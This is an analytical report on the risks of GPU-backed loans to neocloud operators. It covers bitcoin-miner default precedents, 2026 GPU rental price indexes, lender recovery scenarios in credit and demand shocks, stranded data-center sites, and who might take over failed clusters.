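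There are reasons to expect a bigger discount on GPUs than on planes. McNulty points out that aircraft have certified appraisers, standard maintenance records, an international registry and a resale market that goes back to the 1970s. A bank can therefore estimate reasonably well what a ten-year-old jet is worth. The first GPU rental index on Bloomberg terminals dates from 2024, and a buyer may know little about how hard the previous owner ran the chips. A sale that takes six months also uses up little of a plane's working life but may use up a tenth or more of a GPU's.

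### What lenders to bitcoin miners got back

The closest precedent in computer hardware is the wave of defaults by bitcoin miners in 2022 and 2023. Miners had borrowed against machines that can only mine. Bitcoin then fell from almost $69,000 in November 2021 to about $16,000 a year later, which sharply reduced demand for the machines.

Mining machines are priced by the terahash, a measure of speed, and a typical model of the time ran at about 100 terahashes. According to Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor, efficient machines peaked at about $119 per terahash in May 2021 and were below $16 by the end of December 2022. CleanSpark, a miner that still had cash, paid a similar price in November 2022, buying 3,853 machines at $15.50 per terahash.

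The Iris Energy subsidiaries that defaulted that month owed about $108 million to NYDIG, a bitcoin finance company. Iris said their machines were earning about $2 million a month, against debt payments of $7 million. A Canadian court appointed a receiver for them in February 2023.

Stronghold Digital Mining agreed in August 2022, without going to court, to hand over about 26,200 machines, and its lenders canceled $67.4 million of debt. Core Scientific filed for Chapter 11 in December 2022 and agreed two months later to give NYDIG about 27,400 machines to settle $38.6 million of debt.

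| Borrower | Debt | Mining capacity | Debt per terahash | Value of machines at end-2022 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris subsidiaries | $108m | 3.6m terahashes | $30 | $57m, or 53% of the debt |
| Stronghold | $67m | 2.5m terahashes | $27 | $39m, or 58% |
| Core Scientific (NYDIG loan) | $39m | About 2.7m terahashes, if the machines were typical | $14 | $43m, more than the debt |

The last column is calculated from the Hashrate Index price. The amount NYDIG eventually made from the machines does not seem to be public. It pursued Iris in court and received $20 million in a 2024 settlement, which would take its recovery to about 71 cents on the dollar before legal costs. Stronghold's lenders agreed their deal when machines were more expensive, so part of their loss came from holding the machines while prices fell.

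The lenders' results depended mainly on how much debt was left on each machine. Core's loan had about half as much debt per terahash as the others, so its lender could take the machines at a depressed price and still roughly break even. The other lenders lost money mostly because the market price of the machines collapsed. Any forced-sale discount was probably small compared with that drop, although defaults like these also helped push the market price down.

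Bitcoin-mining machines are more vulnerable to fire sales than GPUs, because every possible buyer depended on the price of bitcoin and the machines had no other use. GPU owners have many kinds of customers, and when one AI company loses revenue, a rival can gain it. But GPU demand also depends on investors' enthusiasm for AI, and most customers could lose that support at once.

### What chips rented for in 2026

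Rents matter to a lender because a working chip resells for roughly what it can still earn. Latent Space, a technology newsletter, reported in October 2024 that H100 rents had fallen from $8 an hour to less than $2 in about a year. Feeley notes that a composite of H100 spot prices kept by the research firm SemiAnalysis fell about 57% from the second half of 2023 to October 2025.

Compute then became scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared looking for it in early 2026 to booking seats "on the last flight out". Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, rented for $2.31 an hour in early March on an index kept by the data company Ornn. The price had reached $4.95 when the investor Tunguz wrote about it in April. It rose to $6.11 on May 30, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落* (2026), and fell in June, but was close to $10 by November 8.

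Rent for the older H200 was more erratic. In May it dropped from $7 to about $4 within three weeks, as BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* reported. By November it was above $7 again.

The Ornn figures below come from SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, and those from Silicon Data, another index company, from 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

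| Chip | Kind of price | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | Ornn, completed deals | $10.87 an hour, down 24% from mid-October |
| B200 | Ornn, completed deals | $9.07, down 9% from November 8 |
| H200 | Ornn, completed deals | $6.53, down 16% from November 11 |
| B200 | Silicon Data, spot | November up 28% on May |
| B200 | Silicon Data, 12-month contracts | November up 22% on May |
| B200 | Silicon Data, 24-month contracts | November up 14% on May |
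| B300 and GB300 | SemiAnalysis, contracts | November down 10% on October |

These numbers can all be right, because Silicon Data compared November with May, while the falls on Ornn's index are from peaks only weeks earlier. But the two companies also disagree about how much the B200's price rose between May and November. Silicon Data reported a 28% rise, while Ornn's late-November price was 48% above even its highest price in May.

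GPU rental price indexes differ partly because they measure different kinds of rental. Customers who need chips immediately pay the spot price, which rises more in a shortage than the price of a two-year contract. In Silicon Data's figures, spot prices rose twice as much as 24-month contract prices. Location, network speed and the number of chips also affect the price, so an index can move because the mix of deals has changed.

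The methods also differ. Ornn counts completed deals. SemiAnalysis builds its contract index from surveys of neoclouds and their customers, and its spot composite mostly from prices collected automatically, with survey data added only for the H100. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the composite rejects price jumps that look implausible and carries a source's last price forward for a while if the source stops updating. These rules are sensible protections against bad data, but they could delay the first signs of a real crash.

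Most deals are private, and no active futures market gives a price for next year or the year after. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) complain in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* of a lack of well-built indexes other than SemiAnalysis's own. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells this data and advises lenders, but few people in the market seem to dispute the point.

Their own figures give some idea of what the market expected in July, when a GB300 rented for $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract but about $4 on a six-year one. If the first year is worth $6.75, an average of $4 over six years implies about $3.45 an hour for the remaining five. So owners willing to sign for six years were accepting roughly half the one-year rate for most of the term. A lender that valued its collateral at the one-year rate would have badly overestimated it.

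### How large was the November overhang?

On November 30, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply". A few days earlier, SemiAnalysis had told clients that it saw signs that prices were cooling more broadly, and its first example was SpaceX.

SpaceX cut its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15 to $15.50 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, a fall of up to 35%, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). The new price was about what Anthropic and Google were paying for much larger quantities, so small customers were no longer paying a scarcity premium.

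SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at around $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below Ornn's price at the time. Some of that discount is normal, since customers expect an older chip to cost less next year. But it also means that SpaceX, one of the best-informed suppliers in the market, was willing to lock in a lower price.

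SemiAnalysis attributed the 10% fall in contract prices to new supply, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of 2026 lenders had wanted five-year contracts, so nearly all new chips went to customers who could sign one, and few were left for shorter rentals. Several large blocks of capacity then came onto the short-term market together. More than 600 megawatts were coming from neoclouds that Nvidia supports, most of it for contracts of one to three years. Another 300 megawatts needed new tenants because of a US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. SpaceX was building three gigawatts and planned to offer capacity without waiting for customers to commit. Buyers could already reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027 and had begun to bargain over prices.

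Musk replied that there were now two markets, with prices falling for groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for some large, tightly connected clusters (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises as Smaller Deployments Get Cheaper*, 2026). Musk rents out large clusters, so he has good reason to talk up their price. His company's offer of 50,000 H200s at below the market price doesn't fit his account well, unless prices are rising only for newer chips. But he was also publicly looking to rent GB300s for SpaceX's own use, which a company with a real glut would not need to do.

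There were also some signs of weaker demand. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the price of tokens, the units AI companies use to bill for their models' work, had plunged while GPU rents rose. Customers were using far more AI, but their spending growth had slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most. If AI companies earn less per token, they'll eventually resist paying record rents for the chips that produce them. More efficient chips and models can delay that by producing more tokens per rented hour.

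A larger test could come in 2027 if Anthropic stops renting computing power from SpaceX. Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 and could leave on 90 days' notice after early 2027, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). An Anthropic executive told analysts that the deal would not last beyond the middle of the year, but Musk said Anthropic had told him it would very probably rent more. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to re-let or use far more than 50,000 old chips.

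By early December, rents had fallen by between a tenth and a quarter from very high peaks. The B200 still rented for nearly four times as much as in March on Ornn's index. The fall was much smaller than the collapse in mining machine prices, and extra supply seems to explain more of it than weaker demand. But the cause makes little difference to a lender holding repossessed GPUs, because either one reduces what the chips can earn.

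### From rents to resale prices

Chip values tend to fall faster than rents because running costs stay the same. In the previous section's hypothetical cluster, a chip rents for $2.50 an hour and costs 60 cents an hour to run, so it earns $1.90 an hour. If the rent halves to $1.25, the chip earns 65 cents, a fall of 66%. If buyers expect the lower rent to last, they will cut their offers by about two-thirds.

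Used chips held their value well in 2026. Telecom Ramblings' *Why colos are moving up the stack into bare metal and GPUaaS* (2026) put the June price of a used H100 at 60% of its original price. The article's writer, Bernie Margulies, has an interest in high prices because his company arranges GPU loans and insurance on resale values. But he also warned that the figure would fall as new generations shipped. If that figure is right, an H100 bought in mid-2023 had lost 40% of its value in three years, compared with 50% under CoreWeave's six-year accounting schedule.

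Part of this strength came from the price of new servers. Liu reported in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* that shortages of memory chips and other parts had quickly pushed up the price of new Nvidia servers. Used servers become more attractive when new ones cost more. If memory became cheap again, used GPUs could lose value even if rents held steady.

### Why a running cluster is worth more than loose servers

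A cluster in place comes with staff, power and customers, and a lender loses most of these if it unplugs the servers.

One problem is that the hardware breaks often, and a buyer of loose servers doesn't know which chips are about to fail. McNulty cites records from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, the training run had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. GPU faults caused 148 of them, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. Projected over a year, these two kinds of fault give a failure rate of 9%.

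Networking also makes a cluster hard to move. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, and the cables and switches that connect them are designed for one layout in one building. Much of this would have to be designed and tested again at a new site. If Musk is right about the two markets, customers were also paying more for this connection in late 2026. A lender that split a 50,000-chip cluster into lots of 2,000 would then be moving the chips from the market where rents were rising to the one where they were falling.

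Buyers would also need data-center space for the servers. IREN, formerly Iris Energy, needed $5.8 billion of hardware to fill 200 megawatts, according to Telecom Ramblings. At that ratio, $1 billion of servers needs about 34 megawatts. Only 1.4% of North American data-center capacity was vacant at the end of 2025, so many buyers who wanted the servers would have no room for them, and those with room could ask for a lower price.

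Downtime adds to the loss. If a cluster with four years of useful life left spends three months in crates, it loses about 6% of its remaining potential earnings, and probably more, because rents are usually highest in the early months.

Even the solvent buyers who should prevent a fire sale may not want uninstalled servers. SpaceX can borrow tens of billions of dollars, but when Musk sought capacity for it, he wanted only GB300s that were already installed and switched on, from suppliers with strong software support and physical security.

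More people can buy servers sold separately. A university or small cloud company that could never take over a whole cluster may want ten eight-chip H100 servers. Buyers abroad may also pay well, where export rules allow it. So breaking up a cluster of older chips need not be a disaster. Breaking up a cluster of GB300s makes less sense, because the smallest sensible unit is a rack of 72 chips.

### What would a lender recover?

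Suppose an SPV buys $1 billion of servers with a $700 million loan, which it repays in equal amounts over five years. Nishball and colleagues put typical GPU loans at 70% to 80% of the hardware's value, and say banks want cash flow of at least 1.3 times the debt payments. At 1.3 times, cash flow could fall by 23% before the SPV missed a payment.

The SPV defaults after two years, when it still owes $420 million. In a credit shock the servers are worth $600 million, the same 60% that Margulies gives for used H100s. The lender sells them at that value and spends 10% of the proceeds on the sale. The remaining $540 million repays the loan and leaves $120 million for the borrower's other creditors.

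In a demand shock the servers are worth $250 million in their best use. Assuming the lender has to accept 25% less, including its costs, it gets about $188 million, enough to repay 45% of the debt. The 25% discount falls between Pulvino's 14% for weak sellers and his 30% for sales to financial institutions in recessions.

The result depends a lot on how much the borrower has already repaid:

| | Credit shock: sale brings $540m | Demand shock: sale brings $188m |
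|---|---|---|
| $700m loan, repaid evenly over five years ($420m owed) | Paid in full | 45 cents on the dollar |
| $700m loan, nothing repaid ($700m owed) | 77 cents | 27 cents |
| $900m loan, repaid evenly over six years ($600m owed) | 90 cents | 31 cents |

If nothing has been repaid, the lender loses money even in the credit shock, when the chips are in demand and sell at their full value. Feeley's example also assumes a $700 million loan with nothing repaid after two years. He assumes resale values fell 57%, as H100 rents did, which leaves $430 million of collateral and a recovery of about 61 cents on the dollar before costs.

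The $900 million loan roughly resembles CoreWeave's Dalton loan, whose lenders rely on Meta's rent and would not expect to sell the chips. The table shows how little the chips alone would protect those lenders if the rent stopped.

With the rent and running costs used above, the servers' value would fall from $600 million to $250 million if rent fell 44%, from $2.50 an hour to about $1.39. H100 spot rents fell by more than that between 2023 and 2025, during an AI boom. A 17% fall in rent, to about $2.08, would be enough to eliminate the lender's cushion on the five-year loan, because the lender breaks even after sale costs when the servers are worth $467 million.

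Some lenders have protection against this. Nishball and colleagues describe backstops in which Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's GPUs at agreed prices if nobody else will pay more. In their example, the guaranteed rent for a GB300 is $3.68 in the first year, when the market price is $6.75, and averages $2.36 over six years. Those rents would cover the debt payments but leave the neocloud's owners with little or no profit. A backstop protects lenders only on the clusters it covers, and in a severe demand shock Nvidia would face many claims just as its own sales were falling.

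In the demand shock, most of the lender's loss comes from the lower value of the chips. Even if it sold them for the full $250 million, it would recover only 60 cents on the dollar. The fire-sale discount accounts for about $62 million of the $232 million loss.

A lender that is not short of cash can avoid losing that $62 million by waiting to sell, but only if the chips stay in use. With four years of life left, servers worth $250 million lose roughly $5 million of value a month. A lender that stored them for a year while waiting for better offers would lose about as much as it had hoped to save. If it found someone to run them instead, it could collect rent until it sold them.

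## What becomes of data-center sites and of capacity not yet built?

Lenders can move repossessed chips to another building, but the data center and its grid connection stay in place, and the neocloud usually owns neither. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave leased essentially all of the 49 data centers it operated from, according to measuredai's *Neoclouds*, a survey of the industry. Many neocloud landlords, including Core Scientific, TeraWulf and Hut 8, are former bitcoin miners that secured large grid connections before AI companies wanted them.

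A site is stranded if nobody can finish it, power it or lease it at a price that covers its cost. Energized sites, which have a working grid connection or their own power supply, are the least likely to be stranded. Sites that exist only as plans are the most likely, but their owners have usually spent little on them. Half-built sites can lose the most money, because their owners have spent a lot and have nothing to lease.

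### Which sites would be stranded?

In a credit shock, a site with power and a modern building should find a new tenant fairly quickly, since so little data-center space was vacant in 2026. This mainly depends on whether the building suits the chips. Besides electricity, a liquid-cooled rack needs pipes, pumps and a strong floor, most of which a bitcoin mine lacks. Buildings can be refitted, as Core Scientific's halls for CoreWeave were when they went from H100s to GB200s to GB300s in barely two years, but each time those halls had a tenant with the money to fill them.

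A remote data center has fewer possible tenants than one near a city. Companies can train models almost anywhere with cheap power, such as Ward County in West Texas, where electricity costs about 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, but services that must respond quickly to users work better near cities and network hubs. Having fewer possible tenants would matter most in a demand shock, when tenants could choose among many empty buildings.

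A buyer of a half-built site compares the cost of finishing the building with its value once leased, regardless of what the owner has already spent. Suppose a 100-megawatt building costs $1 billion and would be worth $1 billion with a tenant paying today's rent, but the owner runs out of money after spending $400 million. In a credit shock, a buyer can spend the remaining $600 million and still get a building worth $1 billion, so the site might sell for up to $400 million. If a demand shock halves the building's value to $500 million, nobody will spend $600 million to finish it, even if the site already has power. If the owner had instead spent $600 million before stopping, finishing would cost only $400 million, so a buyer would pay up to $100 million for the site.

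Whether a neocloud's failure stops construction depends on who is paying the builders. At the sites Fluidstack rents, the landlord borrows the money to pay for the finished data center. At Core Scientific's sites, CoreWeave funds the construction and recovers up to $1.5 million per megawatt through lower monthly fees. In Ward County, the landlord, Ionic Digital, supplies little more than a site with power, and its tenant Nscale must pay for the rest. If a neocloud lost its lenders, it would leave unfinished halls at the sites where it funds construction, but halls funded by a landlord might be finished and then sit empty.

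Planned sites can fail even when money and customers are available. Nscale planned to install 23,040 Nvidia GPUs at Loughton in Essex, England, by early 2027, using 50 megawatts at first, and to rent them to Microsoft. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) cites an October 18 report in The Telegraph that Microsoft had ended the agreement. Grid officials had told Nscale that they could not supply enough power until the 2030s, and the project was already behind schedule.

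Nscale's spokesperson said its relationship with Microsoft remained "strong and long-term" and that their other contracts were unaffected. The company remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power. Microsoft's account of the decision is harder to find, so the power delay may not have been its only reason. But chips were scarce that October, and Microsoft, a customer with strong finances, had already signed up. If Nscale can't find another source of power, the site can't be used for AI this decade.

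CoreWeave also withdrew as the anchor tenant of Horizon, a two-gigawatt campus that the AI company Poolside planned in the Permian Basin in Texas. It left after Poolside failed to get the first GPU cluster running by an agreed deadline. A replacement tenant for a site at this stage has to believe both that the building will be finished and that the power will arrive on schedule.

Help from a stronger company may also come too late for a planned site. Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio campus takes effect only once financing, land, power and compute procurement are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

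### How a failure reaches the landlord's bondholders

Neoclouds sign leases of 10 to 15 years and fill the buildings with chips that measuredai estimates earn premium rents for two to five years. Most of their customers sign for two or three years, some for five. In Haynes Boone's *Moerdler in Bisnow* (2026), the data-center lawyer Jeffrey Moerdler calls neoclouds "WeWork 2.0", after the office-sharing company that signed long leases, rented out desks for short periods and went bankrupt. He worries that hyperscalers use neoclouds as a stopgap and will leave once their own data centers are ready.

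CoreWeave says that long-term customer contracts back most of its debt. On October 20 it said that revenue from these contracts would repay the related loans with interest even if no customer renewed, according to *芯片的大买主们，快没钱了？*, a Chinese analysis of chip buyers' finances (俊熹, 2026). That should reassure the lenders who financed the chips, but it doesn't help the landlord much. A five-year contract can repay a chip loan in full and still leave five to ten years of rent owing on the building. To pay that rent, the neocloud has to buy new chips and find customers for them. Nscale's lease in Ward County runs for 10.5 years, long enough to do this about three times.

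If a neocloud fails, it can reject the lease, and the landlord loses the income that was supposed to repay its own debt. Some landlords depend on a single tenant, as Ionic does on Nscale. Five landlords have together sold more than $15 billion of bonds against leases with Fluidstack. Only one of the five bond issues repays all its principal during the lease. The others leave 60% to 85% due at the end, so those landlords will have to refinance, and new lenders will look closely at who is renting the building by then.

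The 100-megawatt building shows how the losses might be divided. Suppose the landlord borrowed $800 million of the building's $1 billion cost by selling five-year bonds at 7%. The landlord repays 30% of the principal in equal yearly amounts, and the remaining $560 million is due when the bonds mature. The neocloud pays rent of $180 million a year, or $1.8 million per megawatt, close to what Fluidstack has agreed to pay TeraWulf at Lake Mariner in New York State. The neocloud fails after two years, when the landlord still owes $704 million, and no guarantor covers the rent.

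In a credit shock, the landlord finds a new tenant within six months at the same rent. Meanwhile, it loses $90 million of rent and owes its bondholders about $49 million. Over the first two years it collected about $155 million more than it paid bondholders, so it can make those payments if it kept a third of that surplus.

In a demand shock, the building stands empty for a year and then rents for $90 million a year. During the empty year, the landlord has to pay its bondholders $97 million. If it manages to, the new rent roughly covers the later payments, but not the $560 million due at the end. The building cost about 5.6 times its original yearly rent. At the same multiple of the new rent, it is worth about $500 million, so the landlord can't refinance the whole debt. The landlord loses its entire $200 million investment, and the bondholders would recover about 89% of what they were still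 owed.

That is much better than the 45 cents on the dollar that a chip lender recovered in the previous section's demand shock. A building can house several generations of chips, so its value lasts longer than four to six years. But the recovery depends on finding a tenant. If nobody wanted the building and a buyer paid $1 million per megawatt for its grid connection alone, the bondholders would get $100 million of the $704 million they were owed when the neocloud failed.

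Landlords have begun to lease sites directly to AI developers. On December 1 Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with a developer of frontier AI models. TeraWulf has a 20-year agreement with Anthropic for 401 megawatts at a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky. A direct lease removes the risk that an intermediary neocloud fails, but the landlord then depends on the AI developer, whose own income would fall in a demand shock.

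Sites let to neoclouds are already harder to finance because big investors prefer tenants with investment-grade ratings, according to CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns*. Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), an AI-generated market note, reports that two landlords brought junk bonds to market on December 7 after a two-month freeze. Both bonds were for buildings that don't depend on a neocloud's rent. TeraWulf was seeking $5.25 billion for Hawesville, where Google is backing Anthropic's rent, and Applied Digital was seeking $1.49 billion for a Louisiana building that it is letting to a Meta subsidiary.

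### Do power connections hold their value better than chips?

Feeley expects most of the recoverable value from failed neoclouds to be in sites that already have power, because he argues that GPUs can be replaced and grid connections can't. He cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures showing that the median US power project completed in 2025 took 61 months to go from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation. Projects totaling 2,061 gigawatts were still waiting at the end of that year.

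These projects are power plants and batteries that would supply the grid. Data-center developers apply to a utility for power through a different process, so the five-year figure does not predict how long a new data center must wait. The delays still matter to data centers, because utilities need new plants to serve them. Loughton is more direct evidence of a long wait, though it is in another country.

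Developers can also avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power. The neocloud Crusoe has lined up 155 gas turbines and generators totaling about 3.8 gigawatts. A grid connection is worth what it saves a buyer in time and in the cost of such equipment. If turbines became cheaper or easier to get, connections would lose value even if demand for AI didn't fall.

The bankruptcy of Poolin, once one of the world's largest bitcoin-mining pools, put a market price on two energized sites in West Texas, at Pyote and Tarbush. The sites stopped mining on July 10, 2026, and Poolin filed for Chapter 11 on July 22. By then its bankers had contacted more than 335 possible buyers, including hyperscalers and AI companies, and had received seven letters of intent. These details come from ElevenFlo's *Poolin Technology Files Chapter 11, Lines Up $52M Sale to Thor CALAP*, an AI-assisted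 summary of the court filings.

  

Thor CALAP made the opening bid of $52 million, offering $15 million for the property, power rights and equipment at Pyote and $37 million for the power rights and equipment at Tarbush, according to The Block's *Former bitcoin miner Poolin files Chapter 11, sets $52 million floor bid* (2026). Most of the bid was therefore for Tarbush, which came without land because Poolin uses the land there under an agreement with its owner.

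Hut 8 won the auction for Poolin's Texas data centers with an offer of $140 million in cash and other consideration, 2.7 times the opening bid. The losing bidders included DigiPower X and a company acting for Fluidstack. NewsBTC's *Hut 8 Wins $140M Bid For Poolin's Texas Data Centers* (2026) noted that the sale still needed court approval at a hearing scheduled for September 29.

An opening bid is only a minimum price, so the jump to $140 million does not show that the sites nearly tripled in value. A better comparison is the $41.7 million at which Lonestar Taproot, one of the two Poolin affiliates in the case, valued its property and equipment in its May accounts. Poolin's affiliates had also lost $8.8 million selling surplus mining equipment. They had ordered too much because early talks with the utility pointed to as much as 600 megawatts, but the utility at first allocated only 100.

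Core Scientific's history supports the same conclusion. It handed mining machines to a lender in its 2023 settlement but kept sites that later became valuable to AI companies. CoreWeave now leases about 590 megawatts across five of them. In July 2025 it agreed to buy the whole company for $9 billion in shares, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal.

In both cases, though, a booming industry wanted sites that a struggling one had built. Poolin's sites attracted high bids because AI companies needed power. In an AI demand shock, Hut 8, Fluidstack and most other likely bidders would be in trouble together, and it is unclear which other industry would want hundreds of megawatts in West Texas. The evidence therefore supports Feeley's claim for a credit shock but hardly tests it for a demand shock.

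Even if grid connections keep their value, they are worth little compared with the chips they power:

| Asset | Price or funding | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific's purchase of a grid-connected site in Oklahoma | $444m for 440 MW | $1.0m |
| Hut 8's bid for Poolin's sites | $140m for 100 MW, if the allocation has not changed | $1.4m |
| Applied Digital's bonds for a building in Louisiana | $1.49bn for 150 MW | $9.9m |
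| TeraWulf's bonds and own money for Hawesville | $6.25bn for 401 MW | $15.6m |
| IREN's AI hardware | $5.8bn for 200 MW | $29m |

The Oklahoma price comes from Nordqvist (2026), *Core Scientific pays $444 million for 440MW Oklahoma power position*. The comparison is rough because some of these figures count all the power a site can draw and others only the power available to computers. But a chip lender that advanced 80% on IREN's hardware would be owed about $23 million per megawatt. A grid connection worth $1 million or $1.4 million per megawatt would repay about 5% of that, and the landlord usually owns it, so the chip lender has no claim on it. Feeley is probably right that power will outlast the chips, but it can protect only lenders whose collateral includes the site.

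A durable asset can still lose most of its value, as the fiber network of the telecoms company Global Crossing did. The company said the network had cost more than $15 billion to build. In December 2003, after a bankruptcy, Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million, as Feeley recounts. With $200 million of remaining debt, that price valued the whole business at about $600 million, or 4% of the cost of the network. The cables went on carrying traffic for years. The parallel with data centers is limited because engineers kept finding ways to send more data through existing fiber, which made the glut worse. Newer chips also get more computing out of each megawatt, but power was still scarce in 2026.

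### What would a lower advance rate do to new clusters?

If the advance rate falls from 80% of the chips' cost to 50%, the owner of a $1 billion cluster has to put in $500 million instead of $200 million. An owner with only $200 million has to build a smaller cluster:

| Advance rate | Owner's money in a $1bn cluster | Largest cluster $200m can support |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100m | $2bn |
| 80% | $200m | $1bn |
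| 71.42% (CoreWeave's May 2026 loan) | $286m | $700m |
| 50% | $500m | $400m |

No published loan agreement seems to show a cut from 80% to 50%. CoreWeave's first big chip loan, in 2023, advanced about 70%, according to Data Gravity. Its $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 advanced 90%, according to The Energy Mag's *From MinerFi to ComputeFi* (2026), and the Dalton loan was due to advance slightly more. However, these loans closed, and the largest neocloud negotiated them. A small company that was offered 50% and gave up would leave no public record.

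Lenders seem to have become more cautious. In early October some banks and asset managers asked for stronger protection in a financing project that Nvidia was promoting, 俊熹 reports. An investor quoted there says banks usually assume that GPUs lose their value over three to four years, while Nvidia thinks its best chips can earn money for up to ten. A lender that expects a shorter life will lend less against the same chip or want its money back sooner. Still, some smaller companies with a customer could borrow. HIVE, another company with roots in bitcoin mining, borrowed $129 million against a contract with the AI developer Cohere.

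The extra $300 million would not make a cluster much more expensive to run. If the owner paid 15% for it instead of 7%, the difference would be $24 million a year. At the chip prices used in the earlier examples, that is about 16 cents per rented chip-hour, which customers would readily pay in a shortage. Raising the money would be harder. If all of the $46 billion that analysts expect CoreWeave to spend in 2027 went to chips, the company would need $9.2 billion of its own at an 80% advance rate, about as much as it expects to collect soon in prepayments and deposits. At a 50% rate, it would need $23 billion.

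A neocloud that can't raise its share of the funding can lose its data-center space as well as the loan. SemiAnalysis' *How to price a GPU loan* explains that a new neocloud needs a customer, a lender and a data center at the same time, and that data-center operators want the customer and the lender in place before they rent out space. Construction delays can also hold up the loan. CoreWeave's March loan pays for chips only when they are going into a working data center for a customer, so a late building can leave CoreWeave with a chip order it can't fund.

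Conversely, a building can be ready before its tenant can afford the chips. At the end of March, CoreWeave was using just over 1 gigawatt of the more than 3.5 gigawatts of power it had under contract. At IREN's cost per megawatt, equipping the other 2.5 gigawatts would take about $72 billion of hardware. If CoreWeave could not borrow enough, it might owe rent on empty halls.

In a credit shock, chips that neoclouds fail to buy would mostly go to richer customers, so Nvidia's sales might not fall much at first. Chip production could suffer later. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, considers cloud companies' spending and finances when it plans capacity, as its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors on October 15. New chip factories take years to build, so if TSMC held back on new capacity because neoclouds were short of money, chips could still be scarce after lenders returned. In a demand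 shock, richer customers would also cut their orders, so no one would take the neoclouds' place.

Bloomberg Intelligence already expects neoclouds to build less. On December 7 it cut its estimate of their capital spending for 2027 through 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, Ad Valorem reports. It attributed the cut to high interest rates, weak junk-bond markets, and delays with power and permits. These are problems with funding and construction rather than demand. If the $515 billion difference had all gone on hardware at IREN's cost per gigawatt, it would have equipped nearly 18 gigawatts of data centers. Other companies may build some of that capacity instead.

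### What would AI developers lose?

Much of the capacity behind Anthropic's commitments to Nscale ($45 billion) and Lambda ($35 billion) does not exist yet. Lambda had under 100 megawatts in operation in mid-2026, according to measuredai. Its goal was nearly 3 gigawatts by 2030, but it had not explained how it would reach that. Lambda raised more than $1.5 billion from investors in November 2025 and arranged a $1 billion credit facility in May 2026.

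Suppose that hardware costs half of what Anthropic will pay over the life of each contract, roughly the ratio in the earlier example of a cluster rented to startups. Lambda would then need $17.5 billion of hardware and Nscale $22.5 billion. If lenders advanced 80% of that, the two companies would have to find the other $8 billion themselves, and if lenders advanced only 50%, they would have to find $20 billion. Having Anthropic as a customer should help them borrow, but Anthropic's credit isn't as strong as Meta's, as Google's backing for its rent at Hawesville shows.

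If the capacity never arrives, Anthropic could lose any money it paid in advance, but in a credit shock the delay would hurt it more. Anthropic would have to look for other chips in a market that had just lost two large future suppliers, and new sites take years to build. TeraWulf, for example, expects to finish building Hawesville by 2028. Contracts can provide for compensation, as Microsoft's does if Nebius delivers late, but a neocloud that has run out of money may not be able to pay.

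Anthropic has other sources of compute, including SpaceX, Google's own AI chips and up to 2.3 gigawatts at Hut 8 sites that Fluidstack operates. Some of these depend on the same lenders and landlords, so a severe credit shock could delay several of them at once. An AI developer that had placed most of its future orders with one neocloud would have fewer alternatives.

In a demand shock, a customer might welcome a delay, because a supplier's missed delivery date may let it leave a contract signed when rents were higher. CoreWeave similarly left Horizon after Poolside missed its deadline. Neoclouds with late projects could lose contracts that they had counted in their backlog and needed to borrow against.

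## Who would take over the capacity?

After a neocloud fails, different companies can own, run and use the chips in its cluster. In a credit shock, existing customers would probably keep using most finished clusters while ownership passed to lenders, funds or richer companies. In a demand shock, few companies would bid, so much of the capacity would end up with lenders that couldn't sell it and with companies that had already promised to take it or pay for it.

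Google and Nvidia have given the largest of these promises, or backstops, and their terms settle part of the question before anyone fails.

### The candidates

| Candidate | Legal right | Motive | Means | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main customer (Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI) | Its service contract, and sometimes a right to take over the lease | Keeping its service running | Strong for hyperscalers, weaker for AI developers | It doesn't own the chips |
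| Guarantor (Google, Nvidia) | Whatever its backstop provides | Limiting its own loss, or gaining scarce space | Strong | It may get a building without chips, or chips without customers |
| Lenders with a hired operator | Their claim on the chips or the SPV's shares | Recovering the loan | They need no purchase money | They depend on someone else's engineers |
| Stronger neocloud | None until it wins a sale | New customers and power | Weak in a credit shock | Its own debt |
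| SpaceX | None until it wins a sale | Rental income and its own AI work | Large borrowing power | It relies on a few tenants |
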